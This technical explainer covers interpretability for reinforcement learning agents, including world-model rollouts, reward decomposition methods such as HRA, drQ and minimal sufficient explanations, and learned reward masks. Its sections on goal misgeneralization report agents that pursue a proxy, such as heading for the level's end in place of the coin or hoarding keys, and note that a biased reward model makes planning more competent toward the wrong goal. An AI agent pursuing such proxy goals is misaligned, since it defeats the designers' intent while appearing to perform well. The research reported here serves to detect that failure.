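# Reward decomposition and value attribution as explanations of what a reinforcement learning agent valued

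## What a predicted future shows and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. Researchers can turn those predictions into pictures and watch the predicted future frame by frame.

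Pictures of a predicted future don't show what in that future counted for or against an action. Two families of methods try to supply this information. Reward decomposition splits a predicted reward or value into named parts, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, and attribution traces a value back to features of the situation. How well either explains an action depends on which "why" question a person has in mind and on how the agent uses its estimates to choose an action.

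### Reward, return, value and policy

Suppose a robot has to leave a room. Its state at any moment is where it stands, where the door is, and whether the vase on the way is still upright. At the start it can choose between two actions, a short route that passes close to the vase or a detour that avoids it. Its designers set the rewards at −1 for every step, +10 for reaching the door, and −8 for knocking over the vase.

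The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones discounted by a factor gamma (γ) for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Let gamma be 0.9. The short route takes two steps, and the robot hits the vase on the first step one time in four, so the expected return is −1 − 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1. The detour takes four steps and never touches the vase, so its expected return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9, or about 3.85.

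The robot has to estimate these numbers. Its estimate of the return from a state is that state's value, and its estimate of the return after taking a given action there is the action's Q-value. The policy is the rule or network that picks the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to one action, from stochastic policies, which give every action a probability.

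Q-learning is a standard way to learn the estimates. After each action, the agent moves the old Q-value a little towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus gamma times the best Q-value in the next state. Each update combines all kinds of reward into a single number, so you can't tell from the final 5.1 that the door contributed 9, the steps −1.9 and the vase −2. A room with no vase and a door worth about 7.8 would give the same 5.1.

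### The parts of a world-model agent

Dreamer is a line of world-model agents from Google DeepMind. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration.

An encoder compresses each camera image into a short vector. A recurrent network keeps a running memory, which it updates from the previous memory, the previous vector and the last action. The memory and vector together form the latent state, which is the only input to the rest of the agent. The latent dynamics network predicts the next vector from the memory alone. The model can therefore run without new images by repeatedly picking an action, updating the memory and predicting the next vector. The result is an imagined rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory"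 for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for imagined ones.

Several smaller networks take the latent state as input. The reward head predicts the reward at that step, and another head predicts whether the episode continues. The critic estimates the return from that state onwards, and the actor gives the probability of each possible action. During training, the world model and the actor together generate imagined rollouts. Both the actor and the critic learn from these rollouts, and the critic also learns from stored real experience.

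The decoder turns a latent state back into an image. During training, DreamerV3 must use it to reconstruct the model's inputs, which keeps the latent state informative. Across 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A latent state trained this way may include the colour of the floor simply because the floor fills much of the image. A feature's appearance in a rendered frame is therefore weak evidence that the reward head or the critic uses it.

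The rendered frame is also a side output, since the actor, the critic and the reward head take the latent state as input, not the frame. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes decoding the imagined training sequences of Dreamer 4, the next generation, "for visualization". Other designs omit the decoder. Oh treats including one as a design choice, and gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing agent whose model predicts rewards, values and likely actions but need not reconstruct any image.

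When a world model has no decoder, researchers can fit one afterwards. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes fitting a decoder to the latent states of a trained, frozen world model. In a task with a T-shaped block, the decoded frames placed the block correctly but blurred its rotation, and irrelevant objects nearly vanished from the imagined part. In a robot-arm task, irrelevant blocks were missing or in the wrong place. The paper attributes the misplaced block to the decoder "hallucinating". So a vase missing from a rendered frame could mean that the world model has dropped it, or only that the decoder failed to draw it.

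### What the frames leave out

Suppose the decoder is perfect and renders the robot passing the vase and reaching the door. The value of that future may be high because the robot reaches the door, because the vase stays upright, or because the floor is grey and rooms with grey floors happened to be easy in training. The frames would be identical in all three cases.

Predicted futures also stop early. DreamerV3 predicts 16 steps ahead during training, but its discount factor (gamma) is 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away still has half the weight of an immediate one. If the agent received the same reward at every step, the first 16 steps would supply less than 5 percent of the return. The critic estimates the rest as a single number, without predicting any frames.

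An agent of this kind outputs actions, vectors and predicted quantities. It doesn't explain its actions in words, so anyone who wants to know why it acted has to work that out from these outputs.

A world model can also help by generating images of what would have followed an action the agent did not take. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, argued that seeing this outcome still does not tell a person why the agent declined the action. They added a reverse world model to DreamerV3. Given the outcome the user wanted and the action the user expected, it generates an image of the state that should have come before. If the image shows a pallet of a different colour, the user may guess that the colour mattered. This is still a guess, because the reverse model learns from the agent's past experience without the reward data,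 and neither the critic nor the actor is run on the state it generates.

### Three questions inside "why"

Reward decomposition is meant to explain why the robot took the short route by comparing expected gains and losses. Compared with the detour, the short route brings the door's reward sooner (+1.71), takes fewer steps (+1.54) and risks the vase (−2). The gains from speed outweigh the risk to the vase by about 1.25.

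Attribution is instead used to find which features the estimate depends on, such as whether the value would change if someone moved the vase or painted the floor. Floor colour earns no reward and so could never appear in a list of gains and losses, yet the critic may rely on it heavily as a cue. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates three things to explain: an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and the agent's prediction of the outcome. A score for each feature's share in the value explains only the prediction. The earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) states that such scores, computed on a value function, explain it as a predictor and have no relation to how the agent performs or behaves.

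It remains unclear what the agent would pursue if features that occurred together in training were separated. If a blue carpet led to the door in every training room, a robot that heads for doors and a robot that follows blue carpets would act alike, and their value estimates could agree in every room they had seen. They could be told apart only in a room where the carpet leads somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known case, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent that earned reward only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level.

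Later work has made this measurable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents on levels where pursuing the true goal and pursuing a proxy lead to different behavior, and scores them on a proxy reward not used in training. In one game the agent needs keys to open chests, and the test levels have at most three chests within reach. An agent that carries more than three keys there probably overvalues keys. This evidence comes from the agent's behavior in a changed environment rather than from a reading of its values.

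*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate world model can make things worse if the reward model used in planning has a systematic bias, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The agent's rendered futures would also look better, even though the bias remained.

### How a value estimate relates to the choice

All of this leaves open whether the value had anything to do with the action. That depends on the design of the agent.

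In the simplest case, an agent computes a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest one. Correctly explaining the differences between the Q-values then explains the choice. Adding 100 to both routes' Q-values doesn't change how the robot ranks them, so it takes the same route. A feature that raises every Q-value by the same amount may therefore be the largest part of an explanation of the estimate without explaining the choice.

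Other agents search at decision time. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the agent simulates candidate action sequences, scores each imagined rollout with a reward predictor and a value function, executes the action it has selected, and starts again. The choice depends on the predicted futures of both the selected plan and the rejected ones, which can be very numerous. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) counted 45,000 predicted transitions for a single plan with one common search method. Frames from the selected plan don't show the rejected alternatives. The value is also not always the only influence on a search. In MuZero, as Oh explains, a learned prior over promising actions guides the search along with the value estimates, and the agent typically takes the action that the search visited most often.

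This class has no sharp boundary. Bansal and colleagues replaced the search with a trained network that drafts a plan and revises it three times, using the latent states the world model predicts for it. This takes 20 predicted transitions. The plan's predicted consequences still affect the action, but the controller never compares alternative plans to choose the best. It also has no reward to decompose, because it learns from the distance between predicted latent states and the latent state of a goal image.

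Hafner and colleagues state that the DreamerV3 agent samples its actions from the actor network "without lookahead planning". The critic influences those actions only through training. During training, the agent estimates the return that follows each imagined action, using predicted rewards and the critic's value for what lies beyond the horizon, and subtracts the critic's value for the starting state. The action becomes more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative, while a separate term keeps the policy from settling too early on one action. Deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent acts. The trained agent does not use imagined rollouts to choose actions either. If someone renders the future that the agent predicts at the moment it turns left, that rollout is a reconstruction made for the viewer, and the agent did not use it to choose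 the turn.

In Dreamer 4, actions are tied even less closely to value estimates. The actor learns only from the sign of that difference, so a small advantage and a large one count equally. A second term keeps the actor close to a frozen earlier policy that imitates human players, so some of its actions may reflect what people did in the recordings more than what the value head estimated.

The actor and the critic may rely on different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this in agents without a world model by giving the actor and critic separate networks for processing the image. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It only needs to know whether to accept or reject each part to act well, but to predict the return it also needs to know how many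 parts are still to come.

Their measurements on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, are consistent with this. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network carried 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20 percent less. Information that identifies the action taken between two successive moments was 23 percent higher in the actor's network and 48 percent lower in the critic's. Both networks also carried more information about the value of the state, by 37 percent in the actor's and 41 percent in the critic's.

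These figures do not apply directly to DreamerV3, because its actor and critic read the same latent state. But the actor and critic are still separate networks with separate training objectives, so they can weigh the vase, the door and the floor differently. Testing whether floor colour affected a Dreamer agent's choice requires changing the colour and measuring the effect on the actor's action probabilities as well as on the critic's value estimate.

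## Splitting a value into named kinds of reward

Ordinary Q-learning gives the vase robot only one total for each route, because the robot receives only the total reward. In reward decomposition, the environment returns a separate reward at each step for each component, such as the door or the vase, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each component.

### When the parts add up

Let R_c(s, a) be the reward in component c for taking action a in state s. The total reward is the sum over all components:

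R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Now fix a policy. The component value Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of R_c alone, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows that policy from then on. For every state and action,

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The proof needs only the rule that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) also prove the result for weighted sums in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They add that each component may depend non-linearly on the state, so requiring the reward to be a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks.

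The fixed policy is essential because all the component values have to describe the same future behaviour. Suppose someone instead works out the vase robot's best result for each component separately. The door's value is highest on the short route (9), the step penalty is smallest there too (−1.9), and the vase penalty is zero on the detour. These add up to 7.1, but the better of the two routes has an expected return of only 5.1. This error occurs in some methods for learning component values.

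### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first used decomposition to divide up the work of learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each of several subagents its own reward function. Each subagent reports its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which selects the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. They found that the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if the subagents use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, but behaves suboptimally if each subagent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward.

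*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to speed up learning by splitting the reward into components. The architecture (HRA) is a network with a separate output for each component. The researchers reasoned that a component is easier to learn if it depends on only a few features. They tested HRA in a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, giving each location its own component. HRA clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network (DQN) with the same layout, and it scored above human level in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers knew that the summed values generally differ from the optimal ones, and they accepted a good policy in place of an optimal one. Inaccurate component values do little harm for this purpose as long as the actions score well.

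The component values have to be correct if they are to explain an agent's choices. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) studies programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning and labels each reward with a type. In its test case, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, and there are nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. The total Q-values show only that moving right is best. The decomposed values show that moving right has a higher expected reward from almost every fruit than moving down, and a smaller risk of lightning.

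### Three update rules

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways to learn component values. After each step, all three move Q_c(s, a) a little towards the target

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received in component c, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The only difference is the choice of a′:

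- In HRA, it is the action with the highest Q_c, so each component can have a different one.
- In drSARSA, a decomposed version of Sarsa, it is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory.
- In drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning), it is the action with the highest sum of component values, so all components share it.

Suppose an agent has three actions. "Left" earns gold worth 10 and ends the episode, "right" earns a gem worth 8 and ends the episode, and "wait" earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Gamma is 0.9. All three rules give "left" a value of 10 and "right" a value of 8. They disagree about waiting:

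| Learning rule | Gold component of "wait" | Gem component of "wait" | Total for "wait" | Action with the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | wait |
| drSARSA, 10% random actions | 8.66 | 0.25 | 8.91 | left |
| drQ | 9 | 0 | 9 | left |
| Components of a purely random policy | 4.29 | 3.43 | 7.71 | left |

HRA calculates the gold component as if the agent will go left after waiting, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the gem component as if it will go right, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent can't do both, but the total of 16.2 includes both rewards. The agent therefore waits, and because the values are the same at the next step, it waits forever. drQ calculates both components as if the agent will go left. Waiting is then worth 9, so the agent takes the gold at once.

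This example is a version of one in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which showed that the agent gets stuck if gamma is greater than each reward's share of the two rewards combined. Here the larger share is 10/18, or about 0.56, so with a gamma of 0.5 the agent would go left. The gold is worth more than the gem, so the agent doesn't get stuck from indecision between equally good options.

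The problem also appeared in a maze game where the agent collects fruit and avoids ghosts. With a gamma of 0.9, the HRA-style agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a gamma of 0.4, it played almost optimally, but Laroche and colleagues found that a little noise in the rewards made it unstable because it could no longer detect distant fruit.

The last row of the table uses another target that van Seijen and colleagues tried, in which each component estimates what a purely random policy would earn. These components add up exactly, and in the fruit grid this target worked better for HRA than the original one. But an explanation whose parts add up can still misdescribe what the agent will do. In the example, the agent goes left, while the gem component of waiting is 3.43 because a random agent would often end up with the gem.

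### Why Sarsa values describe a different policy

The values that drSARSA learns have a milder form of the same problem. During training, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon (ε), to keep exploring. With an epsilon of 0.1, it takes the gem about one time in thirty after waiting, which adds 0.25 to the gem component. People usually switch exploration off when they deploy the agent. It then never takes the gem, so the 0.25 comes from a mistake it no longer makes. Near a cliff, the same effect would add a penalty for accidental falls to actions that are safe for the deployed agent.

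A smaller epsilon reduces this error but, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, doesn't solve the problem. An explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent has to try rejected actions often enough to learn accurate values for them. With drQ the agent can explore as much as necessary, because the target is always based on taking the best overall action from the next state onwards.

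### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, every component value in drQ converges with probability one to its true value under the optimal policy. The agent must keep updating every state-action pair, and the learning rates must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

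Laroche and colleagues had already shown that the same choice of next action leads to the optimal total, but their proof doesn't cover the individual components. Standard proofs for Q-learning rely on each update being a contraction, meaning that on average it brings the estimates closer to the correct values. Early in training, the update for a single drQ component isn't a contraction, because its target depends on an action chosen with the other components' inaccurate values. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that it becomes a contraction after a finite number of updates.

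The theorem applies only to tables, where each combination of state and action has its own entry. For larger problems, a method called drDQN replaces the table with neural networks. It uses the same update rule, but its component values are not guaranteed to be correct.

They tested the networks in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures, where they could calculate the true component values exactly. At each stage of training, they computed the true component values of the agent's current greedy policy and measured the average error of the learned values. The error fell almost to zero for drDQN and for the network version of drSARSA, and both learned the optimal policy. HRA's error stayed large and its policy failed.

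In the cell directly below the better treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall until the episode ended, and its component values showed why. Its estimates for the treasure were similar to drDQN's, but it predicted an extra gold reward for every action that did not end the episode. The gold component was estimated as if the agent would still fetch the gold, and the treasure component as if it would take the treasure, much as in the gem example.

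Cliffworld is an easy test for drDQN because each network was linear and had a separate input for every grid cell, which makes it equivalent to a table. The drSARSA result suggests that the error from exploration can be small in practice.

### Comparing two actions

Once an agent has component values, the natural way to explain a choice is to subtract. The reward difference explanation (RDX), which Erwig and colleagues introduced, lists the difference in each component between action a₁ and action a₂:

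Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁, and a negative one is a disadvantage. For the agent with the gold and the gem, drQ's RDX comparing left with right is +10 for gold and −8 for the gem. The RDX comparing left with waiting is +1 for gold and 0 for the gem, because a Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its own policy after one step. This second RDX therefore describes a one-step delay, but a person who asks "why didn't it wait?" might mean a longer one.

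An RDX with many components is hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens it to the components that are enough to settle the comparison. In the 2019 version it has a positive and a negative part, which take four steps to compute:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage, d.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. This set is MSX⁺. Adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until they exceed d will find it.
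3. Add up the differences in MSX⁺ and leave out the smallest. This is the just-insufficient advantage, v.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose combined size is greater than v. This set is MSX⁻, and it shows why every component in MSX⁺ was necessary.

Suppose a delivery robot prefers a direct route to a quiet one, and the direct route's value differs by +6 for delivery, +3 for time, +1 for energy, −6.5 for collision and −0.5 for noise. The direct route is better by 3 overall. The disadvantage d is 6.5 + 0.5 = 7. Delivery alone does not outweigh this, but delivery and time total 9, so MSX⁺ is {delivery, time}. Leaving out time gives a just-insufficient advantage of 6. Collision alone, at 6.5, exceeds this, so MSX⁻ is {collision}. The robot takes the direct route because the gains in delivery and time outweigh the greater risk of a collision.

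If every difference is positive, the chosen action is better for every type of reward, so both sets are empty. In their fruit grid, Erwig and colleagues computed the positive set for every pair of actions under an optimal policy and found that a single reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases.

An MSX depends on a threshold, so small errors can change it. If the collision difference were −5.4 instead of −6.5, the total disadvantage would be 5.9, and delivery alone would outweigh it. Time would disappear from the explanation even though the advantage in time had not changed. Showing the full RDX next to the MSX lets readers see such cases.

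### The designer chooses the names

Nothing in the mathematics determines what counts as a component. Suppose the delivery robot earns its delivery reward only if the parcel arrives undamaged. A designer could reasonably count part of that reward as a reward for safety. She replaces the collision component with a broader one called "safety" and moves 4.5 of the delivery advantage into it:

| Component | Original difference | New difference |
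|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +6 | +1.5 |
| Time | +3 | +3 |
| Energy | +1 | +1 |
| Collision, later safety | −6.5 | −2 |
| Noise | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +3 | +3 |
| Disadvantage d | 7 | 2.5 |
| MSX⁺ | delivery, time | time |

The total reward, the total Q-values and the choice are the same as before. But the explanation is now that the robot took the direct route to save time, and delivery is no longer part of it. Each explanation is correct for its own set of components.

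In general, adding any function f of the state and action to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged, but can make the two component values arbitrarily large. Van Seijen and colleagues state that one reward function has infinitely many decompositions, and they recommend choosing components that each depend on few features because these are easier to learn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that instead separates non-negative from negative rewards, because it takes logarithms of the values and a logarithm needs a positive number.

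In HRA, the choice of components can change the agent's behaviour as well as the explanation. If the designer had combined the gold and the gem into a single component called "loot", HRA would be ordinary Q-learning, waiting would be worth 9, and the agent would go left. In tabular drQ, combining them would change only the explanation.

Some decompositions are still better than others. If a component measures something people can observe, such as crashes or litres of fuel used, its value is a prediction they can check by counting. The 4.5 points that moved from delivery to safety don't correspond to any separate event, so it is much harder to say what would show them to be wrong. An RDX is most informative when someone could have recorded its components without knowing the reward function.

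### Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a standard simulation in which the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Its reward already has natural parts. The agent receives a bonus of 100 for landing safely, a penalty of 100 for crashing and a penalty for using the engines. It also receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. These depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

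Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with all three update rules. The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, but HRA's policy got worse during training. When the drDQN agent fired its main engine near the pad instead of doing nothing, the MSX for that choice consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to be the main reason. They found the same pattern at most other decision points and concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the policy.

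An RDX contains only differences, so a large reward that the agent expects from both actions cancels out. If the craft is likely to land safely whether or not it fires the engine at this moment, the landing bonus won't appear in the explanation. The shaping rewards decide between these two actions, but the landing bonus may still have affected what the agent learned. The explanation still helps a designer see that the agent's moment-to-moment choices depend on rewards that were only meant as guidance.

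The component values also revealed an error. The HRA agent had learned large positive values for the speed penalty, which can never be above zero. The researchers traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Adam can produce small positive values early in training, and the error can grow because later updates use the agent's own estimates as targets.

Unlike Cliffworld, Lunar Lander has no exact ground truth to check the component values against. A successful landing doesn't show that they are accurate either, because the agent acts on their sum. If the crash component is too high by 3 and the speed component too low by 3 for every action, the errors cancel and the agent behaves as if both were correct.

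### Component critics for continuous control

A robot that can set its motors to any strength has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare all their Q-values. Such agents usually train an actor network to choose actions with high Q-values, as estimated by a critic network. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how to split the critic in many such methods by giving it one output for each reward component. Each output learns from its own component's reward, and the actor trains on the weighted sum of the outputs.

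They applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that adds a reward bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the policy from settling too early. The critic's prediction includes this bonus, so the bonus becomes another component. An explanation of such an agent therefore includes a value for future randomness, even though randomness isn't part of the task.

A simple version of SAC with the critic split by reward component performed clearly worse than standard SAC. One reason is that SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component mixes the two critics and makes the sum too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all components from the critic with the lower total. They also used a training method that reduces conflicts between the components' weight updates. With both changes, the new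 version slightly outperformed SAC overall across eight simulated control tasks, although its scores varied more.

For continuous actions they proposed a measure called influence. An RDX needs a second action to compare with, and here there are infinitely many. Influence instead measures how much a small improvement to the action would change if one component were missing:

influence of component i = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

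∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, the direction in which a small change raises the value fastest. Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is a step size. Because the total is the sum of the weighted components, the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of component i's weighted value. A component can therefore be large but have almost no influence if its value is about the same whatever the agent does.

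In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. This agrees with the earlier result, which used a different algorithm and measure. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested one of their diagnoses. A simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course often learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. They suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started it at one hundredth of its normal weight and gradually raised it to the full weight. Over ten trials, the robots moved forward significantly more early in training. This is stronger evidence than a plausible chart, because the researchers changed the reward that the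 measure had identified and the behaviour changed as predicted. However, it supports an explanation of how training went, not of any single action.

Their results also confirm that an agent can behave well even when its component values are wrong. After the agent had learned to land, its value for the crash penalty fluctuated around zero and was sometimes positive. Forcing it to stay negative made the values easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

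One can instead compare the prediction for each component with the reward the agent later receives in it. In Lunar Lander most predictions matched well, but the one for the landing bonus stayed flat at the end of an episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. When the researchers added an input that measured how long the craft had been still, the prediction improved markedly. This check covers only the actions an agent takes. To check the value of a rejected action, someone has to make the agent take it and then let it continue on its own.

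Two of the limits listed by MacGlashan and colleagues matter for explanation. First, component values describe only the policy the agent has learned. Setting the weight of the crash penalty to zero gives the value of the current behaviour without that penalty, but doesn't show how an agent newly trained without it would behave. Second, if a method trains the actor on the returns it collected, the critic's component values are less closely connected to the actions. DreamerV3's actor also learns from predicted rewards, so a decomposed critic would cover only part of what shaped the policy.

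### Robotic Q-maps

Even accurate component values may explain a step too small to show what the agent is trying to do. If a robot arm moves left and several objects are on its left, comparing the values of "left" and "right" doesn't show which object it will pick up. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, avoided this by giving the robot larger actions. The robot chooses a pixel in a picture of the scene, and a built-in routine carries out the whole grasp or landing at that point.

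For each object property, a separate network produces a Q-map, which assigns a Q-value to every pixel. The grasping task uses one map for shape, with a reward of 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and another for colour, with higher rewards for colours further along the rainbow. The robot adds the maps together and picks the pixel with the highest total. Each map's update uses this shared choice, as in drQ. Over ten runs, the robot made the best possible choice about 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for ordinary Q-learning.

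In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube had values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the red cube had 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape. The RDX is therefore +0.54 for colour and −0.229 for shape. Both objects are cubes and earn the same shape reward, so the difference in their shape values must come from something else, such as the estimated chance of a successful grasp, the rewards expected later or error. The natural explanation, that the robot preferred the blue cube for its colour despite its inferior shape, is therefore wrong about the shape. The "shape" map is named after the reward it was trained on, but its values can depend on much more than shape.

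Lu and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which names the component with the highest value for the chosen object. This can mislead, because a component may be high for every object in the scene and so make no difference to the choice.

They then gave the component values to ChatGPT so that people could ask questions about them. The paper's example prompt compares the chosen cube with another blue cube and gives the difference in shape as −0.09, although the listed values imply +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube is worse in both components but has the higher total, which is impossible. A fluent answer based on that prompt could repeat the mistake. Checking that the differences add up would have caught it.

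Lu and colleagues consider their explanations reliable to some extent because the robot performs well. Its success supports the total values, but the shape and colour values need their own test. One such test would be to replace the red cube with a red bowl in the same position and check that the shape value falls while the colour value stays about the same.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

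In a 2026 survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières classifies reward decomposition as a method for explaining a single action. The survey also includes a 2023 method by Rietz and colleagues that combines reward decomposition with a hierarchy of policies to explain the agent's broader policy as well as its individual actions.

In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model defines the components instead of the designer. It reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return them separately. This saves the designer work, but the language model is still choosing one of many possible decompositions. Comparing the sum of the new parts with the original reward would reveal a coding error but not a misleading name.

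Other researchers use decomposition to control agents. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward component its own branch of the value network and uses a language model to help adjust the components' weights during training. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses decomposed rewards to build guardrails for agents that choose actions by their Q-values. In both cases the component values affect the agent's actions, so errors in them could change its behaviour as well as the explanation.

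*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues by dividing each component value into the rewards expected at each future step. This would distinguish two routes with the same collision value if one carried the risk immediately and the other only near the end.

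## Splitting a value by learned factor, by time and by expected outcome

Reward decomposition needs a reward with named parts, which many rewards lack. A robot's only reward may be a bonus for reaching the door. DreamerV3's reward head outputs one number, however many parts the original reward had. Some researchers have tried to find the parts of such a reward in the code that computes it or in the agent's experience. Others split the value by when the rewards arrive or by which situations the agent expects to reach.

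### Components from the reward code

When a program computes the reward, its code may contain parts that the agent never receives separately. The system in *TalkToAgent*, which rewrites this code to return them separately, uses several copies of a language model, each with its own prompt. In its test case, an agent controls two pumps to keep two water tanks at their target levels. The reward is

r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + ‖Δu‖²)

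where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two levels and Δu is the change in the pump voltages since the last step.

One copy, the coder, rewrites the function using a description of the tanks and gives each part a short name. If the new code crashes when the system runs it, a second copy reads the error message and writes advice, and the coder tries again. Once the code runs, a third copy evaluates it. But the evaluator's published prompt covers only alternative control policies, and the paper doesn't describe a test of whether the new parts add up to the old reward.

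The researchers don't report how often the system splits rewards correctly. They do report that, with GPT-4.1, it chose the right explanation tool for about 97 percent of 90 test questions, and they counted how often it failed to write a working control policy. The tank reward is easy to split because it is already a sum of three terms, but a reward that multiplies speed by safety would have no obvious split.

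The system quantifies the parts by running a simulator forward from the chosen action and recording each part's reward at every step. The agent needs no retraining. However, these numbers describe what happens in the simulator, which may differ from what the critic predicted.

The written explanations can also go beyond the evidence. In one example, the penalty for the second tank dominated right after the action, and the language model's explanation was that the agent was prioritizing that tank. But the simulator draws new target levels every 800 seconds, and this action was at 4,000 seconds, so the tank may just have been far from a new target. Comparing the penalty with the one that follows a different action would help distinguish the two explanations.

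### Learned factors of the state

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-Mask, a method that tries to learn the parts of the reward from experience. It needs only the game screen, the action, the total reward and the number of parts. For each part, a mask network selects some of the image features, and a reward network predicts a partial reward from that selection. Training pushes the sum of the partial rewards towards the total reward.

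This alone doesn't determine the split, since one network could predict the whole reward while the others predict zero. Lu and colleagues therefore added training terms that push each mask to let little through and share little information with the others. Another term makes the features insensitive to things known to be irrelevant, such as the displayed score. The partial rewards then train component Q-values, using a shared next action as in drQ. The resulting masks, partial rewards and component values have no names, so a person has to work out what each one stands for.

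In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state where the agent earned both, R-Mask predicted 0.827 with a mask over the gopher and the farmer, and 0.199 with a mask over the ground. Rewards were harder to separate in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike because the player can eat a ghost only after eating a pill.

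Lu and colleagues also measured how often the masked state leads to the same action as the full state. With R-Mask, it did so 85 percent of the time in Gopher and 66 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. A mask that removes nothing would score 100 percent, so a high score means little unless the mask also removes a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version without the terms that encourage small and separate masks scored 88 percent, but its masks let almost everything through.

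These scores matter because R-Mask's Q-values still take the full state as input. The masks show what the reward predictions depend on, but the choice of action can also depend on other parts of the state. In about a third of the Ms. Pac-Man cases, the agent would have chosen a different action if given the masked state.

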